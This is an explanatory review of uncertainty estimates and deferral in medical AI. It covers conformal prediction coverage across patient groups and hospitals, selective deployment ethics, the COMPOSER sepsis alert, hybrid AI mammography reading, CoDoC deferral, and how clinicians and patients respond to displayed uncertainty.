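Here n is the number of calibration patients. With 20 groups, 9,999 calibration patients and a 90% target, a group with a tenth of the patients has coverage between 90% and 92%. For a group with a hundredth of them, coverage could be anywhere from 90% to 100%, so its prediction sets may be much larger than necessary. A randomised version of the method gives exactly 90% coverage.

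Combinations of groups remain unprotected unless they are listed too. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are women, and half of each sex have diabetes. If coverage is 80% for diabetic women and non-diabetic men and 100% for everyone else, it is still exactly 90% for women, men, diabetics and non-diabetics.

### Skin lesions and lymph nodes

Mehrtens and colleagues measured coverage on two collections of medical images, one of photographs of seven skin conditions and one of small squares cut from 50 digital slides of lymph nodes from five hospitals. For the lymph nodes, a network labels each square as tumour or normal. They trained five networks for each task and built adaptive prediction sets, using 500 skin images or 1,000 lymph node squares for calibration. The networks' top answers were right for 77.8% of the skin images and 97.6% of the lymph node squares.

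Overall coverage met its target on ordinary test images in both collections. But among the skin conditions, coverage was above target for ordinary moles and below it for the other six, including melanoma. All seven conditions shared one calibration rule, and the common moles influenced it most.

The lymph node networks were trained on slides from three of the hospitals, and coverage fell below the target at the other two. It also fell when the researchers changed the proportions of tumour and normal squares in the original test set. Recalibrating with 1,000 squares from the new hospitals restored coverage there. This supports local recalibration, but with only 50 slides in the collection, many calibration and test squares probably came from the same slides, which would make this an easier test than one on new patients at those hospitals.

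Calibrating separately for each diagnosis could protect people with melanoma. But Mehrtens and colleagues note that researchers debate whether a hospital with enough labelled images to do this should use them to improve the classifier instead.

When the researchers sorted the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most sets were uninformative because they contained conditions of both kinds.

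### What 90% coverage means for a yes-or-no answer

With two diagnoses, Mehrtens and colleagues show that very different systems can have the same coverage:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One label, correct | 80% | 0% |
| One label, wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Both labels | 10% | 90% |
| Coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy when there is one label | 80 ÷ 90 = 89% | 0% |

A hospital that accepts single labels and defers the other patients would get a useful system in one case, and in the other a system that is wrong every time it answers. More generally, if the allowed error rate is α and a share s of patients get one label, then:

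accuracy of single labels ≥ 1 − α ÷ s

With 90% coverage across all patients, the minimum accuracy among those given a single label is 80% if half the patients get one label, 50% if a fifth do, and zero if a tenth do. The hospital can calculate this worst case without knowing any diagnoses.

System 2 is an extreme case, because its predictor would have to be wrong about exactly the patients it was most confident about. In the skin test, single labels were right more often than the overall target required. Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to the network's confidence, not to the conformal method, and recommend selective classification instead.

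### How pooling hides errors within hospitals

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, published in September 2026, tested whether better coverage for a group also means better coverage for that group in each hospital. Its models predicted death in hospital from data from a patient's first day in intensive care. The study used 106,488 records from 82 eICU hospitals and 58,879 patients from six care units at the single hospital in MIMIC-IV. In each test, the patients used for training, choosing the groups, calibration and testing came from separate hospitals or units.

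For each test, the researchers grouped patients by whether they had the measurement whose availability varied most between sites, and set a separate conformal threshold for each group. They defined the gap as the larger of the two groups' deviations from 90% coverage, whether above or below. Compared with a single threshold, separate thresholds narrowed the average gap for all three types of model in both databases, by a median of 1.9 percentage points.

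Those results pooled patients from all the test hospitals. The table compares them with the average of the gaps calculated separately in 76 eICU hospitals. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Pooled gap, one threshold | Pooled gap, two thresholds | Improvement, pooled | Improvement within hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| XGBoost | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.3 | −0.23 |
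| Neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.04 |

For XGBoost, the separate thresholds made the average gap within hospitals slightly larger. Neither this increase nor the model's pooled improvement was statistically significant, because the two methods gave different sets to only about 1% of patients. The stronger finding is that most of the improvement for the other two models disappeared within hospitals.

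This happens partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. If coverage for a group is 80% at one hospital and 100% at another of the same size, pooled coverage is exactly on a 90% target, although each hospital is 10 points off. Cancellation accounted for most of the lost improvement for logistic regression and the neural network.

Pooling also gives more weight to hospitals where the group is common. Suppose hospitals A and B each have 1,000 patients, and the group without a lactate measurement includes 900 patients at A and 100 at B.

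| | Coverage at A | Coverage at B | Pooled coverage | Pooled gap | Average hospital gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 90% | 60% | 87% | 3 | 15 |
| Method 2 | 86% | 80% | 85.4% | 4.6 | 7 |

Method 1 looks better after pooling because hospital B has little weight in the pooled figure, but Method 2's average gap within hospitals is less than half of Method 1's. The same kind of weighting explained the XGBoost reversal. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor for coverage at each test site as well as the pooled figure.

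The improvement did not extend well to other groups either. Across groups defined by every eligible measurement, the worst gap for XGBoost in eICU was 11.6 points with the two thresholds and 2.0 points with calibration by low, medium and high predicted risk, which produced somewhat larger sets. Calibration by risk has no guarantee for the missing-data groups, but it did better on this wider check for every model in both databases.

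Coverage failed most for the patients who died. For XGBoost in eICU, overall coverage was 89.5% with the two thresholds, but only 16.1% of the patients who died had "death" in their prediction set. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the sets could miss most deaths and still stay close to the overall target. Multiplying every patient's predicted odds of death by four raised coverage of deaths to 59.3% without changing the ranking of patients or noticeably affecting overall coverage. Calibrating by predicted risk and outcome together raised coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but 63.7% of patients then had both labels in their prediction set.

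### Who gets deferred

Deferral by confidence can also help some groups much less than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) uses fluid around the lung as its medical example. As in the collapsed-lung example, a network can learn to look for the chest tube used as treatment, and then fail on patients who have fluid but no tube.

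A made-up example shows what can happen when the system defers its less confident predictions:

| Patients | Number | Right before deferral | Retained | Right among retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, no tube | 100 | 60 (60%) | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Everyone else | 900 | 810 (90%) | 500 | 490 (98%) |
| All | 1,000 | 870 (87%) | 540 | 506 (94%) |

Average accuracy rises, but accuracy for patients with fluid and no tube falls, because many of the network's wrong predictions for them are among its most confident.

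Jones and colleagues found versions of this pattern in all five of their datasets. For photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as deferrals rose. For chest X-rays and two other datasets, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. For pairs of sentences, deferring half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next worst. Using Monte Carlo dropout instead of plain confidence to choose which cases to defer gave similar results.

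These accuracies leave out the deferred patients. In the made-up example, the number of wrong predictions for patients with fluid and no tube falls from 40 to 24, so deferral still helps this group if clinicians diagnose the deferred patients correctly. But a doctor who knows only the 94% average would trust the remaining predictions for this group far too much.

Jones and colleagues also trained networks to minimise the error of whichever group was doing worst. Accuracy in the worst group then improved consistently as deferrals rose, although small gaps remained on the chest X-rays. This method requires developers to know each training patient's group.

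Deferral can also affect some groups more than others. In the example, the system defers 60% of patients with fluid and no tube, but 44% of the others. If deferred patients wait longer for a diagnosis, more of the first group will face that wait. Goetz and colleagues warn that deferral could repeatedly exclude people from marginalised groups, and recommend sending them to an expert clinician so that they get an equivalent standard of care.

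### The dispute over selective deployment

A hospital that knows a model works badly for some group can withhold it from that group. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, compare this with delaying the model until it works for everyone and with releasing it to everyone immediately. They defend selective deployment for a breast cancer algorithm developed using only women's records. Women benefit right away, and men keep their existing care instead of receiving unreliable predictions that could harm them. Delaying the model would make women worse off without helping men.

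Melanoma is a harder case because people with dark skin have also suffered historic injustice in medicine. Vandersluis and Savulescu discuss DermAssist, a Google app for skin conditions. Its model was trained on 16,530 samples, of which only 46 showed the darkest of six skin types. If such an app helped light-skinned patients but harmed dark-skinned ones, they argue, there would be a strong case for offering it only to light-skinned patients while developers urgently collected more data. If it gave dark-skinned patients more false alarms but still helped them overall, they say everyone should have it, with separate accuracy figures for each group. They do not claim to know which description fits DermAssist.

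They give priority to people who are worse off, but large benefits to others can outweigh it. They also set conditions for excluding a group, including openness about the exclusion, easier access to human diagnosis and regulated plans to include the group later. They concede that without such rules, companies might build a product for the majority and never extend it to everyone else.

*Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* objects that better average outcomes are not enough if the people left worse off come disproportionately from groups that already face injustice. This objection applies most clearly to releasing a harmful model to everyone. It applies to selective deployment only if exclusion also leaves people worse off, and Vandersluis and Savulescu assume that it need not. That assumption could fail if clinicians lose skill because software handles most cases, a problem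 Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025) raises in *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare and the Problem of Declining Human Expertise*. The excluded patients, who depend entirely on those clinicians, would then get worse care than before.

Selective deployment also requires a reliable way to identify the patients to exclude, who may not belong to any named group. Vandersluis and Savulescu doubt that uncertainty estimates or out-of-distribution detectors are reliable enough to identify them, and favour delaying deployment if no workable method exists.

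In *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025) propose keeping the disadvantaged group in the programme and changing the threshold for that group. They base this on a bowel cancer test that measures blood in stool and misses more cancers in women. The UK used a threshold of 120 micrograms per gram for everyone, while Sweden used 40 for women and 80 for men. Sweden's thresholds made the proportions of cancers found in men and women more equal, but led to more colonoscopies that found no cancer. Abdulrahman and Trengove recommend this approach when a group is known to be underdiagnosed, follow-up is low-risk and a clinician checks positive results.

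Setting a separate conformal threshold for each group and diagnosis would work similarly, but it would lead to more deferrals instead of more colonoscopies. However, a 90% guarantee for melanoma in people with the darkest skin type would require at least nine melanomas from such people for calibration. The validation data for Google's model contained only one image of that skin type across all 26 conditions.

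## Do trust flags improve clinical decisions?

Deferring patients to clinicians can lower the error rate among the retained patients, but it reduces total errors only if the clinicians make fewer errors on the deferred patients than the predictor would. Suppose a predictor makes 100 errors on 1,000 patients, and the hospital defers the 200 patients with the lowest trust estimates. Those 200 include 60 of the errors, so the error rate falls from 10% among all patients to 5% among the 800 retained. The table shows total errors with two teams of clinicians.

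| | Patients | Errors, predictor alone | Errors, deferral to team A | Errors, deferral to team B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 800 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Deferred | 200 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 70 |

Team A reviews 200 patients and the hospital still makes 100 errors, which can happen even with good clinicians. If similar patients have different outcomes, as with patient K's 50% risk, a clinician with the same data will be wrong about as often as the predictor. Clinicians do better when they have information the predictor lacks, can order another test, or are better at reading that kind of case.

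Deferral gives a net gain over the predictor alone if:

m − c > r

Here m and c are the error rates of the predictor and the clinicians on the deferred patients, and r is the burden of one review divided by the burden of one error. For team B, m − c = 30% − 15% = 15%, so deferral is worthwhile if preventing one error justifies about seven reviews. Kompa and colleagues gave every deferral the same penalty, α, which corresponds to c + r. In practice, c + r differs between patients.

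The condition has to hold for the last patients deferred as well as on average. Suppose the predictor makes 45 errors on the 100 least trusted patients and 15 on the next 100, while team B makes 15 on each group. Deferring all 200 patients to team B prevents 30 errors, but deferring only the first 100 prevents just as many with half the work.

In a hospital where clinicians already review every patient, the deferred patients get the same care as before. The result therefore depends on whether the predictor is at least as good as the clinicians on the patients it doesn't defer.

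### COMPOSER, a sepsis alert that can abstain

Every hour, COMPOSER estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from vital signs, laboratory results and other records. It compresses these data into a shorter list of numbers, then uses a conformal test to compare that list with stored examples from septic and non-septic patients. If the patient resembles neither group closely enough, COMPOSER returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk.

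In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) tested the algorithm, COMPOSER, on records from 515,720 patients at two American academic medical centres. It labelled about 20% of its predictions for non-septic patients indeterminate, compared with 8% for septic patients. Typically, only about 1% of septic patients had an indeterminate result at every point when COMPOSER should have warned of sepsis.

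In the second centre's intensive-care units, COMPOSER gave 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, against 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. But the share of alarms that were correct was similar (24.3% against 23.0%). With the same number of true alarms, the drop in false alarms would have raised that share to about 67%, so either COMPOSER also gave far fewer true alarms or alarms were counted differently for the two measures. The ordinary network also lacked other parts of COMPOSER's design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of abstaining.

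The University of California San Diego introduced COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. If a patient's score was above the threshold, an alert with the main reasons for the score appeared when a nurse opened the patient's chart. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the 23 months before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it.

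| | Before | Expected after, without COMPOSER | Observed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (95% interval 9.8–13.0%) | 9.5% |
| Patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5–51.0%) | 53.4% |

The expected figures come from a statistical model of the earlier months that adjusts for season, age, severity of illness, COVID-19 and other factors. By this estimate, COMPOSER prevented 22 deaths. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse, and responded to more than half by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. Those patients got antibiotics sooner, which makes a real benefit plausible.

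However, mortality fell by only 0.8 percentage points from the earlier period. The other 1.1 points of the estimated benefit come from the model's prediction that mortality would have risen without COMPOSER. Some rise is plausible, since sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter, but the study had no group treated without COMPOSER over the same months to confirm it. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

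Even if COMPOSER saved lives, the study doesn't show whether the indeterminate result helped. The hospitals introduced the predictor, the alerts and the staff training together, and never ran the same system without the option to abstain. Abstaining is mainly meant to avoid false alarms, but the study included only patients who had sepsis and did not measure effects on anyone else. Boussina and colleagues also describe no separate alert for indeterminate patients, so the result seems to have suppressed alarms and left those patients with usual care, rather than prompting a clinician to take a closer look.

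Shashikumar and colleagues had already acknowledged that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggested separating patients with missing data, for whom a doctor could order more tests, from those with unusual data. A trial could settle whether the indeterminate result improves decisions by randomly assigning patients to COMPOSER with or without it. According to *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the San Diego study, few medical AI models reach randomised trials and even fewer show a meaningful benefit in them.

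### Mammograms that AI reads alone

In Dutch breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested a strategy that relies on AI alone when its confidence is high and leaves the other mammograms to the two radiologists. A 2025 release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, describes the study. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues had proposed a similar division of work in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022).

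The researchers used 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht. They used data from half of the women to choose one threshold for the probability of cancer and one for uncertainty, then tested both thresholds on the other half. AI made the decision for 38% of examinations.

| Per 1,000 examinations | Two radiologists | AI when confident, otherwise two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for more tests | 23.9 | 23.6 |
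| Cancers detected | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The team compared eight measures of uncertainty, according to The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*. The best was the entropy of the average cancer probability for the most suspicious region, a measure closely related to plain confidence.

The study was a simulation that kept the standard double reading for uncertain examinations, so its results could differ from standard care only on the 38% that AI read alone. The AI separated cancers from healthy breasts better on those examinations than on the uncertain ones (AUROC 0.96 against 0.87), but its sensitivity was still slightly below that of the radiologists (85.4% against 88.9%). In one case, AI would have confidently cleared a 52-year-old woman with an early, non-invasive cancer. Only the second of the two radiologists had seen anything suspicious.

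A 38% cut in examinations may not save 38% of radiologists' time, because the remaining cases could take longer to read. Radiologists who know that AI has removed the clear cases might also read the rest differently. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would probably not apply exactly to countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Consent is also an issue, since AI alone would have made about 19% of the recall decisions, and most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Radiologists could check every AI recall with little extra work, because recalls are rare.

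### Deferring only where clinicians do better

The mammography strategy defers when the AI is uncertain, whether or not radiologists are likely to do better. CoDoC, a system from Google researchers, tries to apply the net-gain condition directly. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) described the system in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023.

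CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past patient. It estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score level, then defers to clinicians at the scores where they did better. Suppose that among 100 past patients with scores near 0.4, the AI was correct for 70 and clinicians for 84. CoDoC would refer a new patient with that score to a clinician. If the AI was correct for 98 of 100 patients with scores near 0.1 and clinicians for 94, CoDoC would keep the AI's answer. The hospital can also give more weight to finding disease or to avoiding false alarms.

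These estimates are noisy when there are few past cases, so CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores. Smoothing worked better than a simple search for the best thresholds when the researchers had little data, and about equally well when they had plenty. CoDoC needs only the AI's score, so it can work with purchased software that the hospital cannot modify.

In a British test set of 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer, CoDoC deferred some cases to the usual double reading. This lowered recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 while finding as many cancers, and the average number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. These results also come from past records, so the clinicians gave their opinions without knowing that CoDoC would have deferred the case.

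This kind of deferral does not always help. A study in Dhaka, Bangladesh, used chest X-rays to decide which of 23,954 people needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. For three of five commercial AI products, deferring some cases to radiologists raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. To achieve this, radiologists had to read roughly one in every three or four X-rays.

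Deferral did not clearly improve results for the other two products, which were much better than the radiologists. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC defer in up to ten separate ranges of the AI's score and trained it on the test answers. Even then, it barely improved on the AI alone. The radiologists did not outperform the AI by enough at any score, so m − c was too small whichever patients the hospital deferred.

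The opposite happens when clinicians and AI are good at different cases. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the AI at recognising early liver scarring. A system that chose between them performed satisfactorily with 74% to 92% fewer radiologist assessments.

### How clinicians respond to displayed uncertainty

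A hospital can also show clinicians the AI's uncertainty and let them decide how much weight to give its advice. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested this with 30 pharmacists in a randomised trial, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. The pharmacists compared photographs of pills to check that a bottle contained the right drug. Each did 100 checks without AI and 100 with it. With AI, half the pharmacists saw only its advice, while the other half also saw a chart of the probabilities from 50 dropout runs.

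| Situation | Checks per pharmacist with AI | Right, no AI | Right, advice only | Right, advice and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI approves the right drug | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| AI rejects the right drug | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| AI rejects the wrong drug | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| AI approves the wrong drug | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

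Lester and colleagues emphasise that displaying uncertainty helped protect pharmacists from approving a wrong drug on bad advice, with 83.3% of these decisions correct against 76.7% without it. But each pharmacist faced only two such cases, so the percentages represent about 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. Overall, the pharmacists who saw the uncertainty were slightly less accurate than those who saw only the advice, though they were usually faster. The groups' average ages also differed by about seven years, which could have affected the results in a trial this small.

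The balance would change in a real pharmacy, where mistakes are much rarer. Suppose 15 of 1,000 bottles contain the wrong drug and the AI's advice is right every time. At the rates in the trial, pharmacists who see the AI's uncertainty would catch 0.6 more wrong drugs but reject about 50 more correct ones. This probably overstates the false rejections, because the researchers selected cases so that the AI was wrong 21% of the time, compared with less than 2% normally, and more frequent errors would make anyone more suspicious.

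Other studies measured trust. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, pharmacists who saw an uncertainty chart trusted the AI more at the end of the experiment, but their average trust during it was not significantly higher. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of AI outlines on spinal scans. Their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale when uncertainty was shown, and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds.

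More trust and faster review don't help patients if the AI is wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that ten described over-reliance or related biases, and that clinicians sometimes accepted incorrect advice. A useful display should lower trust in wrong answers and raise it in right ones, so higher average trust is weak evidence of a benefit.

### Whether prediction sets fit the decision

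The evidence that conformal sets help people comes mainly from lay participants. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports an experiment in which some people got no help, some got a fixed number of likely answers, and some got conformal sets, which grow when the model is less certain. The fixed lists and the conformal sets contained the right answer equally often, so comparing them tested whether varying the list's length helps. People were more accurate with the conformal sets. Doctors may benefit less, because they already have a shortlist of diagnoses in mind and have information about the patient that the model lacks.

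Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic criticism in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. A prediction set does not show how likely each diagnosis in it is, and coverage is measured as if every omission were equally bad. They use the example of a doctor who assesses skin conditions from photographs. Suppose a model gives psoriasis a probability of 0.70, eczema 0.24 and melanoma 0.06, and the calibrated threshold for inclusion is 0.10, so the set contains only psoriasis and eczema. If missing a melanoma is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary specialist appointment, the expected penalty is 0.06 × 100 = 6 for not referring the patient and at most 1 for referring. If the probabilities are calibrated, they lead to the right decision, which is to refer the patient, but the set omits melanoma, the reason for the referral.

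A larger set can cause the opposite problem. Hullman and colleagues cite a result that prediction sets are ideal for someone who wants the best outcome in the worst case. A doctor with that goal would treat a 2% chance of melanoma the same as a 60% chance, as long as melanoma was in the set. The guarantee covers only the original set, so it no longer applies if the doctor uses an examination to rule out one of the diagnoses.

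Defenders of conformal prediction can reply that most hospitals have enough data for conformal coverage, but not for calibrated probabilities across many diagnoses and kinds of patient. But conformal prediction sets do not necessarily match clinical opinion. For images of abnormal cervical cells, *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that the sets exactly matched the experts' own sets of labels only about a third of the time.

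A newer approach, *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), builds harm into the prediction sets by limiting errors that would lead to severely harmful actions. The method certified an overall limit of 5% for collections of COVID-19 and skin images, but could not support a claim about one type of skin cancer. It could not certify a 1% limit in any of its three settings because there were too few severe cases. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is at most 5%, a developer needs 59 severe cases with no errors, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A 1% limit requires 299 such cases, or 528 if the developer corrects for testing ten claims at once.

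### Who should see the uncertainty

Riley and colleagues recommend that developers always calculate the uncertainty of a predicted risk, but they don't recommend that doctors always present it to patients. Members of patient groups they consulted generally wanted to know the uncertainty. One member's family had heard that a patient with a rare bone cancer had a 70% chance of survival. That member wrote that an interval around the figure might have changed the treatment, and called telling patients about uncertainty "ethically mandatory".

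People who oppose routinely showing the uncertainty in a risk estimate argue that the risk itself already expresses uncertainty. If 30 of 100 similar people will die within five years, nobody knows whether a given patient will be one of them, and an interval around the 30 may confuse more than it helps. Guidance on patient decision aids also warns that uncertainty can be distressing and hard to understand.

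Much of this disagreement depends on whether the interval could change what the patient does. Riley and colleagues describe a man with a 0.5% risk of prostate cancer and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. If he were 85 with several other illnesses, he might decline a biopsy anywhere in that range, but if he were 40 and healthy, he might want more tests because his risk could be as high as 10%. For a patient with a head injury, an interval from 48% to 69% for the risk of death or severe disability may change nothing, because every value in it is high. A sensible default would be for clinicians to mention the uncertainty when the interval includes a risk at which the patient would choose differently, and to explain it to anyone who asks.

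Regulators and hospital buyers need the figures in every case, because they decide whether to allow or use the model. Riley and colleagues want uncertainty presented alongside the other performance information already covered by TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for publishing studies of prediction models that is not legally binding. Shashikumar and colleagues noted in 2021 that the US Food and Drug Administration treats both false positives and false negatives as key factors when it weighs the benefits and risks of medical software.

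When software can abstain, both rates depend on how the developer counts deferred patients. In the opening example, the developer could truthfully report a 5% error rate even though the hospital made 100 errors with team A. A buyer should therefore ask what share of patients is deferred, and what error rates the predictor and the clinicians each have on those patients.
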